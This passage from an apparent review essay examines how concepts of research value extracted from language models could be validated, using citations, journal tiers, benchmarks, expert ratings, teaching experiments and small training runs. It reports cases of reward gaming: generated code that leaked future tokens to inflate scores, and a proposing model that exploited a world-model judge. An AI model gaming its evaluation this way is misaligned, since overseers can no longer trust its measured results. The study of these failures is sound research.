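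A close match shows that the field went in that direction but, as Khosrowi warned, not that the direction was worth taking. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for other evidence. Expert annotators compared 60 of the model's proposals with proposals derived from published papers, and each side won 25 times. Only two of the model's proposals were tested in practice, by a coding agent, and both improved on existing methods.

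### Journal tiers

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, argue against using citations as the label. Citations arrive too late for an editor to know them when deciding whether an idea deserves attention, and they depend partly on venue and author networks. The paper instead uses editors' decisions, labeling each article by the standing of the journal that published it, on a four-tier scale. Gong, Li and Zhou give their models a short pitch with the research question and its theoretical framing, but no methods, results or names.

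In management research, they tested models on 120 articles published after June 2025. The best one had only 4 billion parameters and was trained on 4,479 labelled pitches. It chose the right tier for 59.2% of the articles, where guessing would give 25%. Eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%. The majority vote of a panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members was right for 41.6% of the 89 articles where the vote was not tied.

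The comparison with experts is less one-sided than it looks. Each article received only about three expert ratings, so the vote was much noisier than a vote of 48 people. Editors also normally see the methods and results, which the pitches left out. Still, the model had no more information about each article than the experts did, and it predicted more accurately where the article had appeared.

Thousands of labelled examples could teach a model which topics and theories the top journals favour, so the models' near-chance scores before training don't support Gong and colleagues' claim that surface cues alone can't predict journal tiers. Their test with pitches shortened to a brief statement of the idea is better evidence. A trained GPT-4.1 still scored 49.2%, down from 55.0%, but a smaller model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The larger model seems to have learned something about the ideas, while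 the smaller one depended heavily on how the pitches were written.

Journal tiers reflect what editors value, so they are a poor label for finding out what editors have missed. A concept that picks out valuable work will fail the test if top journals tend to reject that work.

Editors' standards also change. When Gong and colleagues trained a model on articles from 2015 to 2020, it scored 46.7% on the new articles, compared with 58.3% for the same model trained on recent ones. The model trained on older articles put about 50% too many articles in the top tier, which they attribute to rising standards. A test that compares articles from the same month would largely avoid this problem.

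### Benchmark results

Benchmark results are the labels in the record that most resemble the result of a game, because anyone can run two methods on the same benchmark and see which scores higher.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained a system to read descriptions of two ideas for the same goal and predict which one wins on more benchmarks. The ideas might be two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules, for example. The results for both ideas come from the same paper, so differences in set-up between papers don't distort the comparison. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one idea appeared after June 2024, when the training data of the underlying model, GPT-4.1, ended. The system can search for related papers, but only those from before that date.

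After training on 6,000 older pairs, the system was right 77% of the time, while GPT-4.1 without this training was right close to 50% of the time. Wen and colleagues also gave 45 pairs about language models to experts, with five experts judging each pair. The system got 29 right and the experts' majority vote got 22. A gap of seven pairs is weak evidence that the system is better than experts, but the experts' score suggests that the task is hard for them.

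The system might have done well just by recognising which idea was the authors' own, since authors seldom publish a new method that loses to the old ones. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won, which counts against this explanation. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't lead the system to pick them either.

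They then had a language model suggest hundreds of other features that the system might be relying on, such as more complex mathematics or a narrower application. Across 289 of these, the system averaged 81.3% on pairs where the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% on pairs where it didn't. It seems to rely somewhat on such features without depending on any one of them.

This procedure is close to a test of single concepts. To sort the pairs, Wen and colleagues measured how often the winning idea had more of each feature. They discarded features that the winner had more of in over 75% or under 25% of pairs, because they were looking for shortcuts that could mislead the system. Someone looking for concepts that track benchmark success would keep those features. They would also need to ask whether the losing idea had more of the feature. Wen and colleagues asked only about the winning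 idea, so a language model that tends to answer yes would make any feature look like a sign of success.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* uses scores from individual leaderboards, which publicly rank methods on a benchmark. Its 11,488 pairs of ideas all concern language processing. A trained model with 8 billion parameters scored 77.1% and GPT-5 scored 61.1%, but the test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas.

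The results were much worse on 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis, with results published in 2024 or later. The same model scored 45.7% and the best variant 49.1%, compared with 67.5% for the best variant on Wen and colleagues' test pairs. A model that guessed at random but kept its choice when the order changed would score 50%. The new pairs differed in field, date and how the ideas were described, so it's unclear which of these differences caused the drop.

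These studies also give a reason to extract concepts from activations instead of reading the models' explanations, which may leave out what the models know about research. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0% when Wen and colleagues trained it on its own explanations and 77.0% when they trained it on the answers alone. Gong and colleagues saw a similar gap in management research, where a model trained to reason in words scored 40.3%. In the leaderboard study, one model sometimes explained its choice of an idea by saying it was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

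### How far the labels agree

A concept can predict one outcome and fail to predict another. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) compared citation rates with reviewers' scores for 15,002 accepted papers and found a correlation of 0.19 overall and about 0.1 or less at NeurIPS. They also trained models to predict each measure and found that some phrases, including "efficient exploration", pushed the two predictions in opposite directions.

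Tong and colleagues seem to have found much closer agreement, but they compared papers with very different review scores. Their citation-trained judge picked the better-reviewed paper in 88.5% of pairs drawn from the top and bottom tenth of submissions to the conference ICLR, typically 6.1 points apart on a 10-point scale. Hoepner and colleagues studied only accepted papers, which are much closer in quality. Citations and reviews may agree about which papers are bad but disagree about which good papers are best.

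Each label also has its own way of going wrong:

| Outcome label | When it becomes available | What can raise it without making research more valuable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citations | Over several years | Visibility, a popular topic, usefulness as a background reference |
| Journal tier | On publication | Editors' habits, a good fit with a journal's usual topics |
| Benchmark results | As soon as someone runs the comparison | Poorly tuned rivals, benchmarks that suit the method |
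| Resemblance to later papers | After a year or more | Choosing a direction that many people would have taken anyway |

Benchmark results are arguably the most objective measure, but they measure something narrow. A method can win on every benchmark and still solve a problem that nobody needed to solve. Someone who wants a concept for choosing between methods could reasonably rely on benchmarks. Despite their faults, citations are more relevant to a concept about which problems are important.

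### Leakage

A test on past papers is misleading if information about their outcomes has leaked into the model. A language model's training text can include later discussion of a paper as well as the paper itself. A concept vector might then respond to a paper's fame, in which case it would do very well on papers from 2015 but be useless for new ones.

One precaution against leakage is to test the model on papers that appeared after its release. Tong and colleagues did this for 194 pairs from September to December 2025. Scientific Judge scored 81.4% on them, close to its 83.4% on papers from January to July, so leakage probably explains little of its success. Kale and colleagues instead split their papers at random within each year and citation bin. Their test papers date from 2024 or earlier, and the training data of Qwen3-8B, the language model they started from, may include many of them.

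Results can also leak through the text of the paper. Abstracts often state how well a method worked, which nobody knows when choosing what to work on. Hoepner and colleagues found that a model given titles and abstracts picked the more cited of two papers 66.5% of the time, but only 61.5% when it saw just the research hypothesis. Phrases about beating earlier systems consistently raised the model's predictions. A concept extracted from a model trained on abstracts might mean little more than "the authors report a large improvement".

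Guarding against leakage makes the problem of late outcomes worse. When Tong and colleagues counted citations in July 2026, their newest test papers were only about seven to eleven months old, far too recent for even a five-year check.

One solution would be to train a language model only on text from before a cutoff such as 2010, extract concepts from it, and check them against research from the following 15 years. Such a model would have much less text to learn from, and its concepts might be out of date. The model that Gong and colleagues trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 is only a partial example, because its underlying language model had learned from more recent text.

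### From published papers to unpublished ideas

Even a perfect test on published papers would rely on the heavily filtered record that Khosrowi described. A concept that separates good published papers from mediocre ones might not separate ideas that work from ideas that fail, which is what people choosing a project need to do. Including rejected submissions, many of which are publicly available, would help correct for what reviewers filter out, but would still miss ideas that researchers abandoned before submitting them.

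Wen and colleagues tested their system on ideas that had not gone through this filter. They took 35 ideas from an earlier study, none of which had appeared online. A language model had written about half of them, and researchers had written the rest. Researchers had carried out each idea, which took 103 hours on average. Removing ties left 33 pairs, each with a new idea and the existing method it was meant to improve on. The system predicted the winner in 21 pairs (63.6%).

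This is the most direct reply to the objection, and it is encouraging, but 33 pairs are too few to settle the matter. Tossing a coin for each pair would do at least as well about 8% of the time. The system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 78%, a range that includes both chance and the 77% it achieved on published ideas. Always choosing the existing method might also do well if most new ideas fail, so the system's score would mean more alongside the score for that rule. All the ideas were also ways of prompting language models, which are unusually quick to try.

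The test also evaluated the whole system, and checking one concept would take far more work. Detecting a win rate of 55% requires 785 pairs. At 103 hours for each new idea, those pairs would take about 81,000 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work for one researcher.

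## The view that experts, teaching and converging evidence can validate a concept

Every outcome label in the research record is flawed, but validating a concept may not require a perfect one. Psychologists have the same difficulty with anxiety and intelligence, which no single observation can measure conclusively. They combine several imperfect measures and check whether the results relate to each other as a theory predicts. On this view, a research concept deserves trust when experts, teaching experiments and other sources all support it, provided that the sources could have disagreed.

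### Validating a measure without an agreed outcome

The usual way to validate a test is to compare it with a criterion, an accepted measure of whatever the test should predict. An employer, for example, can compare applicants' test scores with how well they later do the job. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) covers tests that have no adequate criterion. Cronbach and Meehl called the quality that such a test is meant to measure a construct. The test has construct validity to the extent that its scores reflect that quality.

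Their example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The test might instead measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also mind failing. More evidence can separate the two explanations. Scores also correlate with other students' ratings of how tense a person is (0.45), with how much a person's thinking is disrupted by painful electric shocks (0.55) and with another anxiety scale (0.68). The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. None of these results would be convincing alone, but anxiety accounts for all of them.

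The argument depends on a theory of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl use the term nomological network for the laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things people can observe. The network has to be explicit enough to yield predictions that could fail. If one fails, the test may not measure the construct, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. Researchers can revise whichever they think is at fault, but must then test the revised claim on new data.

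People also have to accept roughly the same network. If one person counts only physical attacks as aggression and another includes suppressed hostility, the same evidence can support a test of aggression for one and count against it for the other. People can also differ on what makes research valuable, so someone who wants useful methods and someone who wants deep explanations may need separate validations of the same concept.

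Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

### Agreement in the right places

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned the general idea into specific tests. Convergent validity means different methods of measuring the same quality agree. Discriminant validity means a measure doesn't correlate too strongly with measures of other qualities. Testing for both requires at least two qualities, each measured by at least two methods.

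One example comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test was unreliable, which lowers the second correlation, but it could still have reached about 0.48 if the two methods had measured exactly the same trait. The ratings probably reflected how much the children liked each other more than how courteous they were.

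Concept vectors could mislead people in the same way. If researchers extract several vectors from one model and score them on the same abstracts, every vector might respond partly to good writing. Their scores would then agree for a reason unrelated to the concepts the vectors are named after.

The table below shows these tests for the vector for "the method removes a hand-tuned step", with a vector for "confident wording" as a comparison. The correlations are invented. The example also assumes a correlation of 0.30 between the two vectors' scores.

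| Measure | Score for "removes a hand-tuned step" | Score for "confident wording" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Settings the method eliminates, counted in its code | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Confidence of the abstract's tone, rated by readers | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Whether other groups get the claimed gain on their own data | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Experts' ratings of value, after an editor has made the wording neutral | 0.30 | 0.05 |
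| Mentions in news and social media | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The first two rows test whether the vectors are named correctly. Each vector correlates most strongly with the independent measure of its own concept (0.55 and 0.50), and both correlations are higher than the 0.30 between the two vectors. The next two rows test whether the concept tracks value, using two measures of value with different weaknesses. The last row tests a rival explanation, that the concept correlates with visibility.

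Several results would count against the concept. If the correlation with eliminated settings were 0.10, the concept's name would probably be wrong. A correlation of 0.50 with confident tone would suggest the vector partly detects tone. If the score correlated with media mentions but not with other groups' results, it would indicate attention rather than value.

Cronbach and Meehl also suggest squaring such correlations to get rough limits on how much of a score reflects the intended quality. Here at least 30% of the variation in the first vector's score would reflect eliminated settings (0.55²) and at least 2% would reflect tone (0.15²), so the share reflecting eliminated settings could be anywhere from 30% to 98%. The lower limit is itself tentative, because the vector's score and the count might be correlated for an irrelevant reason, such as both depending on how short and simple the methods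 are. Campbell and Fiske also point out that one can show only that a measure differs from the rivals one has tested.

### How well experts judge proposals

Expert ratings are the easiest of these measures to collect, but they help only if experts can recognise valuable proposals. Baig and colleagues built the TASTE benchmark to test how well AI models predict experts' preferences, and also measured how much experts agree.

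Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Researchers agreed on only 53% of comparisons before discussion, barely better than chance, and on 49% afterwards. But when a researcher reported strong confidence, agreement with people outside the discussion was 59% before it and 68% after. Discussion seems to have made the researchers' confidence more informative, although each of these figures comes from only about 60 to 70 comparisons. Averaging the two partners' original scores didn't produce the same improvement.

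A language model sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which experiments could settle. In 21%, they weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, which experiments could not settle.

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher matched the labels 77% of the time. The 19 AI models they tested matched the labels between 41% and 60% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest.

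The 77% figure therefore describes expert agreement on clear cases, and it is uncertain even for those. One researcher supplied about 40% of the labels. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and without them the human figure falls to about 70%. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so the benchmark can show that a concept predicts experts' preferences but not that the preferred projects would have been more valuable.

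Baig and colleagues also asked five of the models which proposal in each pair was more important and which was more novel. The models' answers about importance correlated much more strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) than with the researchers' labels (0.07 to 0.23). Their answers about novelty showed little correlation with their own preferences (−0.22 to 0.12) but a moderate one with the labels (0.36 to 0.51). The models could apparently detect a quality associated with expert preference without using it to choose between proposals. This suggests that extracting only the concepts that drive a model's rankings could miss useful ones.

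TastyBench, which Baig and colleagues cite as related work, uses citations instead of experts. It ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. A model ranks the same papers by comparing short descriptions of their core ideas, and its score is the correlation between the two rankings. Leading models from late 2025 did poorly. But the benchmark has no human scores for comparison, so the task may be impossible with such short descriptions.

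### Judgements that changed after the research was done

Experts might agree about a proposal and still be wrong about how it would turn out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested this by having 43 researchers carry out ideas about prompting language models. Experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the other 24. Each researcher chose preferred topics and then received a random idea within them, so that nobody could pick the idea they thought best.

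The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about it. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers. Si and colleagues compared these scores with the ones other experts had given the written ideas, all on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
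| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Before anyone did the research, the AI's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, though these differences could be due to chance. Scores for the AI's ideas clearly fell more than scores for the human ideas.

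This result shows how expert judgement could validate a misleading concept. If someone had extracted a concept that amounted to "resembles the AI's ideas", experts reading proposals would have endorsed it on every measure, but there is no sign that they would have done so after seeing the results.

Scores before and after were also only weakly correlated within each group. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 among the AI's ideas and 0.16 among the human ones. With so few ideas, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3 for the AI's ideas and from −0.3 to 0.6 for the human ones. The study makes experts' first impressions a poor sole test of a concept, but it doesn't show that they are worthless, because random disagreement among reviewers would also weaken the correlation.

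Reviewers of the written ideas often had to assume that the method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see whether it did and also noticed weak comparisons and high computing costs. Some proposals had benefited from impractical plans. Reviewers praised one AI idea for involving native speakers of several languages, but the researcher used an automatic evaluation instead to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human checking. Researchers dropped planned human evaluations from six AI ideas, including this one, and excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

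The ideas were all about prompting, and the AI system is now old, so the size of the gap may not apply to current models or other fields. The final scores were also expert opinions, though the experts were judging work that included measured results.

### Concepts that experts don't recognise

Experts may reject the concepts most worth learning, because people have had no practice in recognising concepts they lack. One of the grandmasters, for example, said AlphaZero's answer to a puzzle was wrong.

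Cronbach and Meehl reply to this kind of objection with an account of temperature. People first judged heat by touch, and the thermometer gained credibility because mercury rose when things felt hotter. But it also gave more consistent results than touch. Different observers got the same reading, and samples of the same material melted at almost the same temperature. Later, a theory of moving molecules explained why the mercury rose. People now trust the thermometer when it disagrees with their skin. Similarly, psychologists first valued intelligence tests because the scores agreed with teachers' opinions, and later came to trust some scores over those opinions.

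Researchers could validate a research concept this way. It would first have to match experts' judgments on cases they judge reliably, such as proposals with an obvious flaw. Researchers could then come to trust it on disputed cases if it predicted outcomes that don't depend on expert opinion, such as whether other groups can get a method to work.

The comparison with thermometers also shows how much evidence a new concept would need. Scientists could check thermometers against melting points and gas pressures, which anyone could measure repeatedly. If experts reject a research concept and their opinions are the only evidence about it, we can't tell whether they have missed an insight or spotted a mistake, so its supporters could always blame the experts. Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test when it is used in practice, and until its validity is shown, they would use its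 results only as suggestions to confirm by other means.

### Teaching a concept to a student

A student doesn't need to recognise a concept beforehand, so teaching can test ideas that experts wouldn't endorse. Schut and colleagues tested whether chess concepts could be taught to AI students, and the same test could work for research proposals with a few changes.

The student could be a small language model that, before teaching, agrees with the research-value model about half the time on pairs of proposals that differ in the concept. The chess requirement of less than 20% agreement wouldn't work here, because guessing between two proposals already gives 50%. Each teaching example could pair two proposals for the same goal, one with a concept score in the top 2.5% (the cut-off Schut and colleagues used for concepts that appear in a single position) and one with an ordinary score. One copy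 of the student would learn from these pairs and another from random pairs. Both would then judge new pairs, including some unrelated to the concept, to separate learning the concept from general improvement.

Junior researchers could take the same lessons, but the experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose people taught with random pairs choose the better proposal 60% of the time, and people taught the concept do so 65%. The earlier sample-size formula then gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.05² ≈ 1,470 judgements per group, or about 37 people judging 40 pairs each. The real number would be somewhat higher, because one person's answers are not independent of each other.

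Finding out which proposal is better is harder. Carrying out both proposals in each of the 40 pairs, at 103 hours per proposal, would take about 8,200 hours, or four years for one person. The results could also help test other concepts on which the same pairs differ.

Scoring students by their agreement with the research-value model, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, would take much less work, but a student can learn the model's biases as easily as its insights. Suppose a model trained on citations has learned to favour proposals that mention a popular technology, much like the name features that McCoubrey and colleagues found. In a test of 100 pairs where only one proposal in each pair mentions such a technology, the model always prefers that one. Before the lessons the student guesses, and afterwards it agrees with the model on 90 pairs by picking the popular technology.

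Suppose also that the proposals with the popular technology would collect more citations in 60 of the pairs but would be more valuable in only 45. If the student's remaining choices are random, its expected scores are:

| Answer key | Before teaching | After teaching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model's preference | 50% | 90% |
| Citations | 50% | 58% |
| Research value | 50% | 46% |

The lessons easily pass the teachability test and even help the student predict citations, but they make it worse at judging research. The last figure is 0.9 × 45% + 0.1 × 55% = 46%. A crude bias may well be easier to teach than a real insight, because spotting a fashionable term is easier than working out whether a method removes a hand-tuned step.

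Baig and colleagues saw something similar when they gave models examples of researchers' scores and comments. The models often learned simple rules about which techniques a particular researcher liked. In one case, a model identified a researcher's tendency to mark down ideas that relied heavily on synthetic data, and used that tendency to predict the researcher's next choice. Such rules can raise a model's score without improving its judgement of research.

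One safeguard is to teach a known bias to a third group of students. If that lesson raises agreement with the model as much as the new concept does, agreement is not evidence of insight. Another safeguard is to check whether students who learn the concept also get better results from the projects they go on to choose. This follows from a distinction that Cronbach and Meehl take from earlier work on coaching. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores on an intelligence test, the test is probably measuring something real, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure.

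### How much agreement adds

Agreement between sources is most valuable when they make different mistakes. Suppose one in ten candidate concepts tracks research value, and each source endorses 70% of those concepts and 30% of the others. An endorsement multiplies the odds that a concept tracks research value by 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33. One endorsement raises the probability from 10% to 21%, and three independent ones raise it to 59%. If the second and third sources just repeat the first, the probability stays at 21%.

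Real sources usually fall between these extremes. If the errors of *n* equally accurate judges have a correlation of ρ with each other, averaging their scores is as good as averaging the scores of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. When ρ is 0.5, ten judges are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of judges is worth more than two.

AI models are likely to share errors because they learn from much of the same text. *TASTE* includes 18 pairs in which both proposals answer the same question. When shown the question, 16 of the 19 models chose the researchers' preferred proposal at most 36% of the time, so a majority vote would probably have been wrong more often than right. The models tended to reward proposals for answering the question, although they were instructed not to focus on this. Hiding the question raised accuracy on these pairs by an average of 17 percentage points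 for five models from three companies. The sample is small, but errors this similar would be surprising if the models judged independently.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites earlier work on another tendency that language models share. Their reviews pay too much attention to technical validity and too little to novelty, compared with expert reviews. If several models dismiss an unfamiliar concept, they may all be undervaluing its novelty.

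Human experts aren't fully independent of a research-value model either. They read the literature these models are trained on, and their citations help create the training labels. If a citation-trained model and a panel of experts both rate a concept highly, both ratings may reflect the same fashion.

Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree and recommend methods that differ in their data, their setting and the role of the observers. To check the concept "removes a hand-tuned step", researchers could count settings in code, survey people in other fields who use the methods, and have an outside group run the methods on new data. The outside group's result could add more than the opinions of ten more models, because it depends on whether the method works and not on how anyone reads the abstract.

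## The view that small experiments are a partial simulator for AI research

Experts can change their minds about a proposal once someone has tried it, so trying it is a better check than asking them about it. In most fields that takes too long, but in machine learning a researcher can often apply a proposed change to a small model, train it within hours and measure the result. If a concept helps people or AI models choose good changes, testing the changes they choose should show it.

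### What a small experiment shares with a game

The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a task easy to check. People agree on what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the results have little noise, and it is easy to rank solutions by quality. Small experiments have some of these properties:

| | Chess game between programs | Training run of a small model |
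| --- | --- | --- |
| Result | Win, draw or loss | A number, such as the error on new text |
| Repeated trials | As many as anyone wants | As many as the budget allows |
| Comparing alternatives | Play each move from the same position | Apply each change to the same starting recipe |
| Rules | Complete, and no player can alter them | Incomplete, and code can exploit the gaps |
| Goal | The players agree on it | The researchers choose it |
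| Scale | The game itself | Usually far smaller than the models that matter |

The first three rows show why an experiment can be called a partial simulator. Its result is more informative than a chess result because it measures how much better one option is. The other three rows list what an experiment lacks, including any guarantee that a result on a small model will hold on a large one.

The rules are incomplete partly because an idea, unlike a chess move, has to be turned into a program before anyone can test it. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Implementation Lottery*, had AI models write several independent programs for each of a set of ideas about classifying data in tables. They picked the idea whose programs did best on average and kept its best program. On new data, the kept programs beat the baseline by 0.48 percentage points in one set-up and 0.80 in another, but fresh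 programs for the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35. A few tasks produced most of this gap, which was about 0.03 points in the median task. Still, one program's score can overstate how good the idea behind it is, which matters because a concept is supposed to pick out good ideas.

### Turning ideas into code

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a language model to turn ideas written in ordinary language into code, then runs the code on many processors at once. They tried it on two problems: training a small language model from scratch as quickly as possible, and improving a method for teaching an existing model mathematics.

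The system ran a batch of ideas, showed the results to the model that had proposed them, and asked it for more. Within ten rounds, this raised accuracy on the mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford course that set the same problem. It cut the training time on the other task from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

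During development, the proposed programs several times leaked future words to the model that was supposed to predict them. This raised the score without making the model any better at prediction. Si and colleagues closed the loophole by making the model predict one word at a time in the final test. Anyone who tests research ideas by running code has to look for such loopholes, unlike in chess, where a program can't gain anything by changing how the pieces move.

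A run can also fail because the idea was coded badly. On the mathematics task, 84% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ideas ran successfully when Claude coded them, compared with 42% when GPT-5 did. If a trial counts failed runs as bad ideas, a concept that just means "easy to code" will look valuable.

Si and colleagues used the measured scores to train a model to propose better ideas. The average score of its ideas rose, but the best score did not. By the end, 119 of the 128 ideas in a batch for the first task were versions of the same two simple changes. The average score is therefore a poor measure for a concept that should lead people to exceptional ideas.

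### Predicting experiments before running them

A research world model predicts the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in this role on 2,653 experiments that had used 171,862 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor).

The experiments came from nine environments. Each environment has a budget, a test and a reference recipe, which fixes the model, the data and the training method. Six are for training small language models from scratch, two are for training existing models further in mathematics or programming, and one is for making a finished model run faster.

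The *gain* from a change is how much it improves the test score over the unchanged recipe. For the models trained from scratch, the score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text, and lower is better. If the recipe scores 1.000 bits per byte and the changed version scores 0.986, the gain is 0.014.

Wang and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a description of an environment and a proposed change, and asked it to predict the gain. In some tests the model could also read records of earlier experiments. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual gains, which is 1 if the two orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

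A good overall ordering can still miss the best option, so they also had the model choose 3 of 16 candidate changes and calculated its regret:

regret = best gain among all 16 − best gain among the 3 chosen

If the best of the 16 changes gains 0.014 and the best of the three chosen gains 0.011, the regret is 0.003. The regret is zero if the three include the best change, even if the other two are useless.

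| Source of the records | Rank correlation without records | Rank correlation with records | Reduction in regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same environment | 0.506 | 0.774 | 58.2% |
| Other environments | 0.628 | 0.729 | 52.2% |

The rows cover different sets of five environments, so the table doesn't show how much better records from the same environment are. All the environments in the second row involve training ordinary language models from scratch.

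The records mattered more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models in one environment, and the worst model with records (0.638) did better than the best model without them (0.621). Letting Claude Opus 5 reason for longer raised its correlation only from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest reasoning setting raised it to 0.892.

The evidence that records help in a new environment is weaker. In two of the five environments, the improvement in rank correlation could be due to chance, and in one of these regret rose slightly. Each of these environments had only 71 test changes, enough for four separate groups of 16. The researchers shuffled them into new groups 200 times, which makes the average depend less on any one grouping but adds no experiments.

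### A change that helped elsewhere

One of the environments is based on Nanochat, a small open-source language model. One change proposed there was a variant of Muon, an optimiser (the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training). Wang and colleagues also made predictions with a simple statistical method that takes the median gain of the most similar past experiments. This method predicted a gain of 0.018 bits per byte, because similar changes had mostly helped in the other environments. The change actually made the result worse by 0.036 bits per byte.

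The Nanochat recipe already used Muon, so the change could not bring the benefit that others got from adopting it. Claude Opus 5 predicted a loss of 0.035 without any records that could have misled it. But records from other environments also helped the language model, raising its rank correlation in Nanochat from 0.57 to 0.71, while the statistical method's was −0.17.

The value of a research change depends on what the recipe already contains, whereas a chess position has the same value in every game. The value of a concept might also depend on the recipe. A concept that amounted to "uses a Muon-like optimiser" could pass a trial in four environments and fail in the fifth. Researchers should therefore test a concept on recipes that differ in relevant ways and report where it works.

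### Why predictions don't replace the runs

At the prices Wang and colleagues give, predicting the gains of 16 changes costs about $6.30, while a typical experiment costs about $127. This difference could make it attractive to test a concept against a good research world model instead of running experiments.

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to train a model to propose better changes. This would have taken about 25,600 experiments and cost more than $16 million, so they instead scored the proposals with a research world model that was given the records of 100 real experiments.

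At first, the world model picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time. As the proposing model learned what scored well, the world model's accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. In one case, the world model wrongly predicted that an optimiser change would help Nanochat, and the share of Nanochat proposals with this change rose from 30% to 79%. In another version of the training, the researchers periodically ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added the results to the records. The world model's accuracy then stayed at 61% or above, and the share of proposals with the harmful change fell to 8%.

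In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) similarly replace most experiments with predictions but still run about 10% of the groups of proposals. They prove that a systematic error in the predictions can keep the result short of the best possible one, even with longer training.

People who learn a concept may cause the same problem. Once researchers know that a concept is supposed to indicate good proposals, they will write more proposals that have it, including kinds that nobody has tested. A concept that passed one trial would therefore need new trials occasionally.

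A cheaper option is a proxy experiment, a small run used to predict the result of a larger one. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave language models 1,000 pairs of programs for machine learning tasks and asked which would lead to the better result. Three leading models were right 65–67% of the time from reading the code and earlier results, and combining their reasoning raised this to 69%. An AI agent that could also run short experiments did much better:

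| Time for short experiments | Correct choices |
| --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 78.5% |
| 30 minutes | 82.8% |
| 4 hours | 84.0% |

*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61.5% accuracy on a different set of 18,438 comparisons, without such experiments.

Five minutes of running code was more accurate than a great deal of reasoning, but it still gave the wrong answer for about one pair in five, even though Foster and colleagues had left out near-ties. Choices were less accurate when the agent used only part of the data, and much less accurate when it dropped the learning-rate schedule or simplified how a program varied its training examples. The last two were often the parts that made a program good. A short test of "the method removes a hand-tuned step" could go wrong in the same way if it simplified that step.

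Foster and colleagues also used the short experiments to guide an AI agent through 20 research tasks, scored on a scale where 1 is the best published result. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.729, an improvement that was only just statistically significant. When the agent could run every candidate before choosing, it averaged 0.748.

### A trial of one concept

Suppose researchers have extracted the concept "the method removes a hand-tuned step" from a research-value model. They want to know whether the concept helps someone choose which changes to make to a small language model.

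The researchers first write down 16 possible changes. One copy of an AI student then studies examples of the concept, and another copy studies random examples. Each student picks three changes. The researchers record the picks before running anything, and whoever writes the code doesn't know which student picked what.

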